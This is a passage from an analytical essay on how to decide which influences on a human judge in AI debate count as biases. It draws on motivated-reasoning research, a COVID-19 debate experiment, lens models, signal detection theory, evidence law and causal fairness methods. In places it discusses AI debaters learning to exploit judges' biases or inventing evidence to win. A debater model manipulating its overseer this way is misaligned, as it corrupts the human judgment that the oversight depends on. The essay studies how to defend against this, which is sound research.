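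The labels matter when someone tries to correct the verdicts. Dividing both judges' odds by 4 would lower their probability of "safe" from two thirds to one third and reverse their verdicts. This would remove the effect of Tom's hope, but it would also discard what Ruth knew about similar drugs.

Asking Ruth and Tom for their opinions before the debate would tell them apart if Tom's hope affects only how he weighs evidence. Ruth would say 80 per cent and Tom 50 per cent. If his hope also affects what he believes beforehand, he too would say 80 per cent. Tom might instead inflate each argument separately. Two arguments would then raise his odds by a factor of 16, and his verdicts would no longer match Ruth's. They could still match those of a different Bayesian who expects an unsafe drug to produce much worse evidence and therefore finds moderately bad evidence reassuring.

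### Motivated reasoning and different priors

In a larger version of this example, political scientists have argued over why people often reject evidence that is unwelcome to their party. One explanation is motivated reasoning, in which wanting to reach a conclusion distorts a person's thinking. Another is that members of different parties start with different beliefs and update them in good faith.

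Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, examine two standard experiments. In one, researchers describe a study's methods identically to everyone but vary whether its conclusion is politically welcome. In the other, they vary which party endorses the same information. Tappin and colleagues argue that both designs often change other influences on reasoning besides political motivation. For instance, people can have good reason to suspect an error in a study with a surprising result, or to believe a claim endorsed by people they trust. Eronen calls interventions like these in psychological experiments fat-handed, meaning that they change several variables at once.

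*Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* (Little, 2021) makes a more general claim. In a natural model of people who want both to be accurate and to reach a particular conclusion, each person has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a Bayesian with different priors who would hold the same beliefs after any evidence. Comparing how partisans respond to information therefore cannot reveal motivated reasoning, and a Bayesian explanation of their responses does not rule it out.

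An earlier model makes it easy to see how a wish can pass for a prior. In Little, in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, a person who has seen evidence s chooses the conclusion θ that maximises

log f(θ | s) + v(θ),

where f(θ | s) is the Bayesian probability of θ given the evidence and v(θ) is the value of believing it. By Bayes' rule, f(θ | s) is proportional to f(s | θ) f(θ). Adding v(θ) therefore has the same effect as replacing the prior f(θ) with a new prior proportional to f(θ)e^v(θ). Tom's hope corresponds to a difference of log 4 between the value of believing "safe" and the value of believing "unsafe", which is exactly the difference between his prior and Ruth's.

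Wishful thinking and priors both have the most influence when evidence is weak, so a stronger effect under weak evidence does not show which one caused it. In Little's version with normal distributions, a wish of constant strength and a change in the prior mean both shift the conclusion in proportion to the uncertainty left after seeing the evidence, measured as a variance.

Bias can also affect whom a judge trusts, which makes the causal graph harder to draw. Little describes a reader who likes a politician and sees a newspaper accuse her of corruption. To keep believing in the politician, the reader may conclude that the newspaper is biased, even without caring about the newspaper itself. A debate judge could similarly come to distrust a debater because of an attachment to the other answer, and this distrust would look like an assessment of the debater's honesty.

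Some researchers have looked for designs that avoid the equivalence. *Bayesian or biased?* reports two studies in which American subjects stated their beliefs about partisan questions before and after receiving noisy but informative signals. The researchers compared the later beliefs with those of an unbiased Bayesian and found that more analytical people came closer to this benchmark. The comparison takes people's stated starting beliefs as given, so it would not detect a wish that had already shaped them.

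*The Fake News Effect* (2020) instead asked subjects for an estimate that they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying it was too high or too low, and judged whether the source was truthful. Because subjects thought the two messages equally likely to be true, a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source from either one. But the subjects' judgments showed politically motivated reasoning on topics including immigration, crime and climate change. This is stronger evidence than a difference in how two parties respond, but it assumes that the estimates reflect what people really believed. The design could also miss wishful thinkers whose wishes distorted their estimates as much as their responses to the message, because they would look like Bayesians.

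### Sceptical judges in a debate experiment

The same question arises about the judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). The judges were 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical beliefs, and they assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time across sessions.

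| Judges | With a debate: accuracy before → after | With one adviser: accuracy before → after | Debate's final advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1% | 61.4 → 60.0% | 10 points |
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1% | 63.4 → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0% | 59.3 → 64.3% | 4.7 points |

Both groups improved by about 7 points during debates. Debate's advantage in the last column is about three times as large for mainstream judges because the single adviser made them less accurate and made sceptical judges more accurate. The 4.7-point advantage for sceptical judges is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues call it non-significant in their text (p = 0.2), but a figure caption gives p < 0.01. Their test of whether debate's advantage differed between the groups was not significant either (p = 0.13).

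Rahman and colleagues describe both groups as biased judges because both have strong prior beliefs. A designer who applied the label only to the sceptics would need a reason. One possible reason is that the sceptics' general views depart from the scientific consensus. This makes agreement with experts the standard, but a judge who generally agrees with experts can still get particular questions wrong. For example, Rahman and colleagues point out that someone who rightly believes masks work may still misjudge a claim that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones.

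Accuracy gives only weak grounds for singling out the sceptics. They began 2 points behind the mainstream judges in the debate sessions and 4 points behind in the others. They were also better at resisting bad advice. When a judge began with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, sceptics kept the right answer in 60.9 per cent of sessions, compared with 39.5 per cent for mainstream judges. Rahman and colleagues chose the 121 claims partly because their incorrect versions sounded plausible, and a different selection could have shifted these figures in favour of either group.

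A third possible reason is that the sceptics believe what they want to believe, but the verdicts cannot show this. A sceptic who still rejects a true claim after a debate may be protecting a cherished opinion, like Tom, or may have earlier experience that makes official claims less credible, like Ruth. The similar improvement in the two groups doesn't rule out motivated reasoning either, since a motivated person and a Bayesian with a different prior can respond identically.

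### What each remedy assumes

Testing judges on questions with known answers, as the COVID-19 experiment did, can show whether the behaviour Ruth and Tom share is reliable. It cannot distinguish Ruth from Tom, because they give the same answers and so are equally accurate. If four in five drugs of this type are safe, odds of 4 are the right starting point, and Tom's hope happens to make up for what he doesn't know. If only half are safe, both judges are overconfident by the same amount. A developer who uses the test to assign labels therefore assumes that accuracy is the standard for bias, and that judges will behave similarly on questions whose answers nobody knows.

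Another remedy is to learn the biases from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman that infers people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. The researcher must decide in advance what form the biases can take. For Ruth and Tom, even the right form would not be enough to identify the bias. A model with one number for the prior and another for the distortion can learn that their product is 4, but no amount of data will determine the two numbers separately. The model's estimate of each will depend on what the researcher thought plausible at the start.

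Armstrong and Mindermann also discuss an approach by Shah and colleagues that learns the planner. It can start by assuming that a person is close to rational, then adjust the planner to fit the behaviour. With our two judges, a method that starts from a rational planner can fit all the verdicts by changing the prior, so it would probably mistake Tom for Ruth. Alternatively, the method can learn the planner from tasks where the person's aims are already known. For a judge, this would mean measuring how they update on neutral problems with agreed priors, such as drawing balls from an urn. That assumes the same distortion appears in other tasks, but Tom has no reason to hope for a particular ball.

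The remaining way to tell the two judges apart is to change what a judge has at stake while keeping the evidence fixed. One version of Little's model lets people care more or less about accuracy. If Tom comes to care twice as much about being right, his distortion falls from 4 to its square root, 2. With a likelihood ratio of 0.5, his odds then fall to 1 and he becomes undecided, while Ruth's probability stays at two thirds.

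Real experiments are harder to interpret. Little cites studies in which paying people for correct answers reduced partisan differences about political facts without making the answers much more accurate. This fits both sides having little information and wishing for different things. But the money may have changed what people were willing to say rather than what they believed. A larger reward could also make judges read more carefully and so take in different evidence from the same debate. The method assumes that changing the stakes changes only the strength of the wish. Merola, in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, writes that scholars now mostly agree that a successful test must manipulate motivations experimentally, and argues that nobody has yet done so cleanly.

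Even a clean manipulation would find only biases that come from wishes. A judge who favours long speeches out of habit might keep doing so whatever the consequences. Likewise, Ruth's steadiness would show that she was not thinking wishfully, but not whether her prior odds of 4 were reasonable. We would need to know about the safety of similar drugs to judge that.

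## Standards for calling an influence a bias

We have to compare Ruth's prior odds and Tom's hope with some standard of good judgment before we can call the odds reasonable or the hope a bias. In *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot* (2023), the philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that typical cases of bias involve systematic departures from genuine norms. Random mistakes, such as those of a referee whose bad calls follow no pattern, are not systematic.

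Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, defends a rival, functional account that doesn't treat bias as a fault. It defines a bias as whatever leads a mind to one conclusion when the evidence fits several. For example, human vision assumes that light comes from above, and so interprets a shaded disc as a bump rather than a dent. On this account, a judge without biases could never reach a verdict about a drug, because trial data always fit more than one explanation. The functional account may help a designer find influences to put in the graph, but the labels have to separate good influences from bad ones, which requires Kelly's kind of definition.

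Kelly's definition seems to cover too much. A critical review of his book *Bias* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a referee who calls one type of foul wrongly every time, against both teams equally often. He systematically departs from the rules of basketball, but the reviewer finds it odd to call him biased when he favours neither team. Kelly defends his definition as an explication, a sharpened concept that may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The definition seems good enough for debate, since a debater can exploit any systematic error, whatever we call it.

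A bigger difficulty is that a labeller can't tell from the definition which norms are genuine. There are at least four candidates: accuracy, conformity to logic and probability, sensitivity to the truth, and the judge's own endorsement.

### Accuracy and the choice of cases

Under the accuracy standard, an influence is a bias if it systematically makes verdicts less accurate. This fits the purpose of debate, which is to find correct answers. It also lets a developer test influences on questions with known answers, without a theory of how the judge reasons.

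Misleading evidence is a problem for this standard. People once followed the evidence they had and concluded that the sun goes around the earth. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, this belief was false but not biased, because truth is the aim of belief but following the evidence is its norm. Similarly, suppose drug companies left deaths out of every published trial of a type of drug. A judge who relied on those trials would repeatedly be wrong, but the companies would be at fault.

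Kelly, by contrast, argues in *Some Surprising Truths about Bias* that people in cases like this can count as biased because of their social environment, even if their own thinking works impeccably. A developer can correct for the missing deaths without deciding whether to call the influence a bias. But retraining the judge to reason better wouldn't help, because the judge already reasoned well.

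An influence can still be a bias when the judge is accurate overall. The psychologist Cesario has claimed that bias research shows only that people use information that they have learned is probabilistically accurate. Freeman, Johnson and Stroessner (2024) reply in *Accuracy in social judgment does not exclude the potential for bias* with simulations and empirical work in which bias regularly accompanies accurate responses.

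Measuring accuracy also means choosing which cases to average over. Reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, faces the same difficulty. Any piece of thinking belongs to many types of process, some reliable and some not. The problem of choosing the relevant type is called the generality problem.

Suppose a debater quotes a confident cardiologist who thinks the drug damages the heart, and the judge believes it. The figures below are invented.

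| What the judge did, described as | How often this leads to the truth |
|---|---|
| trusting a confident speaker | 55% |
| trusting a doctor | 70% |
| trusting a cardiologist about the heart | 85% |
| trusting a quotation chosen by an AI system that gains from winning | 50% |

All four descriptions are true of the same act, so the label depends on which one we use. Choosing the narrowest description doesn't help, because a type that contains only this judge in this debate is either 0 or 100 per cent accurate, and every correct verdict would count as free of bias.

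A developer has a partial answer that a general theory of knowledge lacks, because the relevant cases are the debates in which the developer will use the judge. This favours the last row of the table. But debaters create those cases by steering the judge towards questions that suit them, and their choices change during training. Accuracy measured on ordinary questions, or early in training, may therefore not hold in later debates.

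### Conformity to logic and probability

Under the standard of logic and probability, an influence is a bias if it systematically makes a judge's beliefs inconsistent. A developer can often check for inconsistency without knowing the correct answer. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a drug causes liver failure but only a 20 per cent chance that it is unsafe. If any drug that causes liver failure is unsafe, the judge has made a mistake, whether or not this drug is safe.

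The same standard can be used to test for effects of speaking order, because under Bayes' rule the order in which evidence arrives does not affect the final odds. If reversing two speeches changes the verdict, the judge has broken the rule. The test works only if the order carries no information and neither speech replies to the other, so it suits opening speeches better than rebuttals.

The test for order applies a presumed norm that like cases should be treated alike. Johnson reports Kelly's suggestion that violating this norm is what good and bad biases have in common. Kelly doesn't think the norm always holds, and his example is Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two identical bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. A debate judge who finds both sides equally convincing also has to pick one. Always picking the first speaker in such cases would treat the sides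 differently, but it would be no less accurate than tossing a coin if each side is equally likely to be right.

A judge can obey every rule of probability and still judge very badly. Someone who starts with odds of a million to one that a drug company is lying can update perfectly on all the evidence in a debate and barely change their mind. Probability theory constrains how beliefs fit together and change, but puts little constraint on where they should start. This is why Little could match motivated reasoners with Bayesians who have different priors, and why Tom's hope passes the consistency test.

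Deductive logic and probability theory can also give different answers about whether an influence is a bias. Someone who reasons "toxic drugs make patients ill, these patients fell ill, so the drug is toxic" commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. But if illness is more common among patients on toxic drugs, their illness is still some evidence of toxicity. Any influence of the illness on the judge's conclusion is therefore a mistake by the rules of deduction, but by the rules of probability it is a mistake only if it is too large.

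### Sensitivity to the truth

Under the sensitivity standard, an influence on a judge is a bias unless it would have been different had the truth been different. The standard is meant to identify influences that lead a judge to the right answer only by luck. For example, if every drug debated this year happens to be unsafe, a judge who calls drugs unsafe because stock photographs of hospital beds are frightening will get every verdict right, but for a reason unrelated to the drugs' safety. The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar condition for knowledge, that a person would not have believed the claim if it had been false.

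We can express the condition in a causal graph by adding a node T for the truth, with T = 1 if the drug is unsafe and T = 0 if it is safe. Suppose the drug is unsafe and the judge is alarmed. The alarm is sensitive if it would have disappeared under the intervention do(T = 0). An alarm caused by reports of patients the drug killed would have disappeared, because the intervention removes the deaths and therefore the reports, but an alarm caused by stock photographs would have remained.

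This is close to what we want from a truth-tracking influence, but the counterfactual depends on both the debaters and the judge. A debater assigned to argue "unsafe" will do so regardless, so we have to predict what it would have said if the drug were safe. If it would have invented deaths and the judge would have believed it, then the judge's alarm is insensitive even when the deaths are real.

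The sensitivity standard fails for background knowledge. Ruth may know that four in five drugs of this type are safe, which justifies her starting odds of 4. If this drug had been unsafe, she would have known the same thing and started with the same odds. Her prior is therefore insensitive, but ignoring it would be an elementary mistake. The same is true of almost any general knowledge that a judge applies to a particular case.

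In mathematics, it is also unclear what it would mean for a true theorem to have been false. A developer could instead ask whether the influence would differ on a similar problem with a different answer. But someone would then have to decide which problems are similar, and this is the generality problem again.

Philosophers still disagree about whether insensitivity is always a fault. Our belief that we are not living in a simulated world is insensitive, because we would still hold it if we were. Kelly concedes to the sceptic that we are biased against such hypotheses, but holds that we can know they are false anyway. *Comments on Kelly* (Berker 2025) objects to the non-pejorative sense of "bias" that Kelly uses in this reply. In *In Defense of Bias* (2025), Kelly maintains that this is a case of "biased knowing". If he is right, a labeller can't conclude that the judge should discard an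 influence just because it is insensitive.

### The judge's own endorsement

The psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke use the term "mental contamination" for unwanted judgments, emotions or behaviour that come from unconscious or uncontrollable mental processing. Whether these are unwanted depends on the person's own view. We can adapt this into a standard for debate by calling an influence a bias if the judge would reject it on learning about it. For instance, if a developer shows a judge that her verdicts tend to vary with the length of the speeches, and she replies that length shouldn't matter, the influence is a bias by her own standard.

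This standard can be applied without knowing the correct answers, and applying it respects the person whose judgment the debate is supposed to extend. It is most appealing on contested questions, where an outsider who calls a judge's values a bias may just disagree with those values.

One of Johnson's examples shows a problem with the endorsement standard. Mary applies to study mathematics, and two evaluators reject her because she is a woman. Mr. T has written a series of books arguing that women are worse at abstract thinking, while Ms. O avows egalitarian principles and just feels that Mary is unsuitable. On learning what had influenced them, Ms. O would presumably be dismayed and Mr. T would see nothing wrong. By the endorsement standard, then, Mary's sex biased Ms. O but not Mr. T, which seems backwards.

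Judges also can't discover most influences by looking inward. Kelly argues that introspection is necessarily an unreliable way to tell whether we are biased. As Johnson explains Kelly's reasoning, people compare their thinking with norms they already accept, and naturally find that it conforms. In the detective-story experiment, judges reported bias almost as often in the unmanipulated debates as in the manipulated ones. A developer would therefore have to tell judges what experiments had found, and experiments usually measure effects on groups.

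Rejecting an influence also doesn't necessarily remove it. A judge who sincerely says that length shouldn't count may still count it. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *Overcoming Bias* (2010), Wilson and Brekke review studies in which people were warned about potentially biasing information. Awareness eliminated the contamination in some studies, but in others people adjusted too little.

### Cue weights in the lens model

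Under each of the four standards so far, an influence gets one label. This is often too coarse, because a judge can be right to use a piece of information but wrong about how much it matters. The lens model, which psychologists developed from Egon Brunswik's work, makes this distinction precise when the standard is accuracy.

In a lens model study, a person makes many judgments from a set of cues, and researchers compare the judgments with the truth. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives the example of physicians who looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and estimated how many months each patient would survive. A cue's ecological validity is how well it indicates the truth, and its utilisation is how much weight the person gives it.

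Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the standard model, which has one equation for the truth and one for the judgment:

Yₑ = βₑ₁X₁ + … + βₑₖXₖ + εₑ

Yₛ = βₛ₁X₁ + … + βₛₖXₖ + εₛ

Here Yₑ is the truth, Yₛ is the judgment and X₁ to Xₖ are the cues. The β terms are the cues' weights, and the ε terms are whatever the cues leave unexplained. Achievement, rₐ, is the correlation between judgment and truth, and the lens model equation breaks it into parts:

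rₐ = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √((1 − Rₑ²)(1 − Rₛ²)).

Rₑ measures how well the cues can predict the truth, and Rₛ measures how consistently the person applies their own weights. G, the matching index, is the correlation between the predictions of the two equations, so it falls when the person's weights have the wrong proportions. C is the correlation between the two equations' prediction errors.

If G = 0.8, Rₑ = 0.7, Rₛ = 0.8 and C = 0, achievement is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.45. With perfect matching (G = 1) and consistency (Rₛ = 1), it would be 0.7, the most anyone could achieve with a linear combination of these cues.

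Such a judge might, for example, score each speech in a debate for how likely it is to be correct, using only the strength of its evidence and its length. Suppose the two cues are uncorrelated and all variables have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A cue's weight then equals its correlation with the truth or with the judgment. Suppose also that the weights that best predict the truth are 0.67 for evidence and 0.20 for length, because correct speeches tend to be slightly longer. The judge instead gives evidence a weight of 0.48 and length 0.64. These weights produce the values of G, Rₑ and Rₛ above, apart from rounding.

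The judge's reliance on length is partly legitimate and partly a bias. We can see this by changing the weights while keeping the random part of the judgments the same.

| Change to the judge | Weight on evidence | Weight on length | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| remove length completely | 0.48 | 0 | 0.42 |
| reduce length to the right proportion | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
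| correct both weights | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

A designer who labelled length a bias and removed its influence would make this judge less accurate. Reducing length to its proper share would not help either, because the judge's random variation would then make up more of each judgment. Accuracy improves only when the judge also relies more on evidence. Underweighting evidence is therefore as much a part of the problem as overweighting length, but a graph that labels each influence as good or bad cannot show that a good influence is too weak. For the accuracy standard, at least, the specification should record both the weight the judge gives a variable and the weight the variable should have.

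*The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses' judgements of written cases with their judgements of realistic physical simulations of patients. The nurses judged the simulated patients less accurately, and in a logistic version of the lens model the decline came from a lower G. They were just as consistent, but they weighted vital signs and symptoms in a way that matched the patients' real risks less well.

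Across many tasks, the average judge does quite well. Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 task environments in 78 papers and found a mean achievement of 0.55, a mean G of 0.81 and a mean Rₛ of 0.80. (The published version, *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), covers 249 environments from 86 papers.) Matching was worse in tasks with more cues. The mean G was 0.88 with two or three cues and 0.71 with more than three. A debate contains far more than three cues, so a judge's weights will probably be poorly matched.

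The averages also show how much accuracy people lose through inconsistency rather than through wrong weights. A formula that applied each person's own weights without variation would be just as biased as the person but less noisy, and it would raise mean achievement from 0.55 to about 0.64.

C can reveal what the designer has left out of the graph. Karelaia and Hogarth found a mean C of 0.03 when experimenters supplied the cues, and 0.13 when people had to work them out themselves. They take the higher value as a sign that people were using information missing from the researchers' models. In a debate, a positive C would suggest that the judge is responding to something true that the specification omits.

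An equation that adds up weighted cues can fit people's judgments well even if people don't reason that way. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) points out that the equation assumes fixed weights, so it can't show how a person's use of cues changes with experience. The paper also notes that people who know little about a task tend at first to rely on salient cues rather than valid ones. This is worrying for debate, because judges will face unfamiliar questions and debaters can choose what to make salient.

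### Bias as a shifted threshold

In signal detection theory, another common model of judgment, "bias" instead refers to the position of a decision threshold. The judge forms an overall impression of how dangerous a drug seems and rules it unsafe if the impression passes the threshold. Impressions vary, but unsafe drugs seem more dangerous on average. The theory separates the judge's ability to tell safe drugs from unsafe ones, written d′, from the position of the threshold, written c.

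Let H be the share of unsafe drugs that the judge calls unsafe, and F the share of safe drugs that the judge calls unsafe. If impressions follow normal distributions with equal spread, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. Suppose that after plain speeches H is 0.69 and F is 0.31, which gives d′ = 1 and c = 0. After vivid speeches H rises to 0.84 and F to 0.50. The judge can still tell the drugs apart equally well, with d′ = 1, but c has fallen to −0.5. In this theory the judge now has a bias towards saying "unsafe".

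Whether that is a bias by the accuracy standard depends on what share of the drugs are unsafe. Accuracy falls from 69 to 67 per cent if half are unsafe, but rises from 69 to about 77 per cent if four in five are. A threshold of −0.5 is ideal when about 62 per cent of the drugs are unsafe and both kinds of error matter equally.

The lens model and signal detection theory miss different mistakes. Achievement in the lens model is a correlation, so it stays the same if a judge adds a constant amount of suspicion to every judgment. Signal detection theory would measure the added suspicion as a shift in c. But it combines all the cues into one impression, so it can't show that a judge gives length too much weight. If length varies for reasons unrelated to the truth, that error only adds noise to the impression and lowers d′, so verbosity bias can appear as a lack of ability rather than as bias.

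### Five influences under four standards

The standards disagree even about one judge in one drug debate. Suppose the debaters are AI systems that sound equally confident whether right or wrong, and the judge believes liars tend to hesitate. Longer speeches are slightly more likely to be correct, but some of their length is repetition, which the judge counts as new evidence. The judge is alarmed by real deaths that the debater wouldn't have invented. Such alarm generally makes verdicts in these debates more accurate, but it also leads the judge to rate "unsafe because of liver failure" as more probable than "unsafe". The judge has the same prior as Ruth, and four in five drugs of this type are safe. One side cites a cardiologist from a field whose experts are usually right. The judge gives some weight to the cardiologist's credentials but, when asked, says that arguments should stand on their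 own and that feelings shouldn't affect a verdict.

| Influence | Accuracy | Logic and probability | Sensitivity | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's confidence | Bias: unrelated to the truth here | No bias: consistent with the judge's beliefs about liars | Bias: the same for a false claim | No bias: the judge stands by it |
| Speech length | Bias only in the excess weight | Bias: counts repeated evidence twice | Mixed: the reasons would change, the padding would not | Bias: the judge disowns it |
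| Alarm | No bias: improves verdicts on average | Bias: makes a part more probable than the whole | No bias: without the deaths there would be no alarm | Bias: the judge disowns it |
| Prior belief | No bias: matches the real share of safe drugs | No bias: Bayes' rule needs a prior | Bias: the same if this drug were unsafe | No bias: the judge stands by it |
| Expert credentials | No bias: these experts are usually right | No bias: expertise can be evidence | Bias: the same if the expert were wrong | Bias: the judge disowns it |

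## Who applies the standard

After a developer chooses a standard of good judgment, such as accuracy, someone has to apply it to each influence in the graph. This labeller has a good deal of power over training. In the drug debate, how they label alarm determines whether a debater learns to give the vivid speech or the slower, clearer one.

### Six candidates

| Labeller | Best knowledge | Interest in the outcome | How others can correct it | Where it already does similar work |
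|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's designers | what the debate is for and what training rewards | want a system that works and that suits the company | outside audits, objections to published labels | fairness audits of hiring software |
| The judge, on reflection | their own values and background beliefs | want their past verdicts to look sound | experiments on their verdicts | trials without a jury |
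| Psychologists | how a style of argument shifts verdicts on average | gain professionally from finding biases | replication, criticism from rival schools | choosing the biases for debate experiments |
| Courts and legislators | long experience of disputes about improper influence | usually small, larger on political questions | appeals, amendments | rules of evidence, discrimination law |
| The public | what people regard as fair | a stake in any political verdict | public argument, elections | the consensus behind discrimination law |
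| AI models | wide reading, and the speed to label every speech | may share a developer or training data with the debaters | tests, retraining, comparison with other models | naming the qualities of a good answer |

Designers know the most about the system, but they may also gain the most from a convenient label. If the debate is about whether the company's next model is safe to release, a designer who labels the judge's alarm a bias makes release more likely. Publishing the labels lets outsiders object, although they can't force the company to listen.

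Judges can draw on knowledge that nobody could infer from their verdicts. Ruth, for example, can explain that four in five drugs of this type are safe. But Tom, who merely hopes the drug is safe, might sincerely give the same explanation. Judges who label their own influences also have to set aside any they label as biases, which is difficult. Trial judges sitting without a jury face the same difficulty when they have to disregard evidence they have heard and then excluded.

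Psychologists can measure how much a style changes verdicts, but they need a separate standard to decide whether that effect is a bias. Liu and colleagues, for example, took their list of biases from earlier research. Psychologists also disagree about standards. Cesario and his critics, for instance, dispute whether accurate social judgments can be biased.

The public has a strong claim to decide what is fair, but most people know little about how a frightening photograph affects a judge. People also disagree on political questions. The mainstream and sceptical judges in the COVID-19 experiment would probably label trust in official claims differently, and a vote would simply favour the larger group.

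### Probative value and unfair prejudice

Courts have had to give reasons for their labels, and American evidence law is a useful example. In a jury trial, the jurors decide the facts, and the trial judge decides what evidence they may hear. The jurors correspond to the judge in an AI debate, and the trial judge to the labeller.

The Federal Rules of Evidence, in *Article IV. Relevance and Its Limits* (2023), set a low bar for relevance. Evidence is relevant if it makes any fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Under Rule 403, a court may exclude relevant evidence if a danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value (its power to prove something). The committee that drafted the rule defined unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", commonly an emotional one.

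In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), the defendant's earlier conviction had both probative value and the power to prejudice the jury. After a fight in 1993 involving at least one gunshot, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault, with using a firearm in a violent crime, and with possessing a firearm as a convicted felon. To prove the possession charge, they had to show that he had a qualifying earlier conviction, and he had one for an assault that caused serious injury. Old Chief offered to concede that he had a qualifying conviction so that the jury would not hear what it was for. The prosecutor refused, the trial court admitted the full record, and the jury convicted him on all counts.

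The name of the earlier crime was relevant because it helped to show that the conviction qualified. It could also lead jurors to infer that a man who had assaulted someone before had probably done it again. The majority quoted an earlier opinion by Justice Jackson, who explained that courts exclude evidence of bad character, although it is relevant, because it seems to "weigh too much with the jury". In lens model terms, a criminal record would be a valid cue that jurors overweight.

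The justices considered two ways of weighing value against prejudice. A trial judge could assess each piece of evidence alone or compare it with the available substitutes. The majority chose comparison because a party could otherwise arrange its case to produce "the maximum unfair prejudice consistent with relevance". Old Chief's concession proved everything about the earlier conviction that the statute required, without the risk of unfair prejudice. By five votes to four, the Court held that the trial court had abused its discretion by admitting the record of that conviction.

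Comparison suits AI debate because training would push debaters towards the same tactic. In the drug debate, the vivid speech slightly improves the judge's understanding, so it has some probative value and might be acceptable if assessed alone. But the slower speech improves understanding more and causes no extra alarm, so a labeller who followed *Old Chief* would reject the vivid speech whenever the slower one was available. The labeller would not have to weigh understanding against alarm, because the slower speech does better on both.

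This reasoning assumes that alarm counts as prejudice, and the dissent in *Old Chief* attacked a similar assumption. Justice O'Connor accepted that the record might have hurt Old Chief's case, but she denied that the harm was unfair, because the record directly proved something the prosecution had to prove. The nine justices disagreed about what counts as unfair even though they had the same record and the same definition.

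O'Connor also thought that a trial judge could limit any harm by telling jurors how to use the evidence, and she noted that the judge in this case had done so. The majority found serious errors in that instruction. The judge had told jurors not to treat the earlier conviction as evidence of guilt, although the possession charge required them to consider it. He had also told them that the conviction might affect Old Chief's credibility as a witness, although Old Chief never testified. A labeller who tells a debate judge to disregard an influence could easily make similar mistakes.

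The majority limited its ruling to proof that a defendant is a felon. It said prosecutors may usually choose their own evidence, partly because jurors may distrust a story with gaps. This is a claim about psychology, and Lempert (2001), in *Narrative Relevance, Imagined Juries, and a Supreme Court Inspired Agenda*, examines the empirical research on juries that the case calls for. Lewis (1989), in *Proof and Prejudice*, argues that Rule 403's threshold for exclusion, that prejudice must *substantially* outweigh probative value, lets too much prejudicial evidence into criminal trials and unconstitutionally raises the risk of error. A developer who copied the rule would also have to choose a threshold, and so decide whether it is worse to lose good evidence or to let in a bias.

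One procedure from evidence law would be easy to adopt. Under Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, prosecutors who want to use evidence of a defendant's other crimes must normally explain in writing before trial what permitted purpose it serves, and why. A debater could similarly be required to say, before showing a picture of a dying patient, which fact about the drug it supports. Ruling on each item individually, as courts do, would be much harder because training may involve many thousands of speeches, and more than three years passed between Old Chief's arrest and the final decision. A labeller therefore needs general rules that software can apply.

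### Declaring which paths are acceptable

Researchers who study discrimination by algorithms already attach general labels to causal graphs. A protected attribute, such as race or sex, can affect a decision along several paths, and the analyst must declare which are acceptable. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call a variable "resolving" if the attribute influences it "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". They call a variable a proxy if it depends on the attribute and should not affect the decision, such as a person's name. They acknowledge that a proxy is, to begin with, only a variable "that we choose to label as a proxy".

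Their main example is admissions at Berkeley, where women were admitted at a lower overall rate than men. The women had applied to more competitive departments, and after adjusting for this, their rate was slightly higher than the men's. Kilbertus and colleagues treat department choice as a resolving variable. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, likewise say that the effect of sex through department choice "is not unfair". The analysis assumes this, and the data do not establish it. Someone who believed that schools had steered girls away from the less competitive subjects could accept the same graph and figures and still call the path unfair. Similar disagreements could arise over the path from race through test scores to an admissions decision, an example in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022).

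A label can also apply to an arrow instead of a whole variable. In an example by Chiappa and Gillam, a sensitive attribute unfairly affects one mediator, which then affects another. Their method subtracts what the unfair arrow contributed to both mediators and keeps the other information they carry. A labeller of the drug debate could similarly mark the arrow from frightening images to alarm as a bias and leave the arrow from understanding to alarm unmarked. The accuracy of the subtraction depends on the accuracy of the equations that specify how much each arrow contributed.

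Labellers may not label every path, so they need a rule for the rest. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptical view, on which every path from the attribute to the decision is suspect unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent view, on which every path is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. If a labeller has approved understanding but not considered alarm, the vivid speech gets credit for only the 0.04 that runs through understanding on the sceptical view, and for the full 0.19 on the benevolent view. The benevolent view seems dangerous for debate, because training will reward any bias that nobody thought to label. But on the sceptical view, a good kind of argument that the designers failed to foresee gets no credit.

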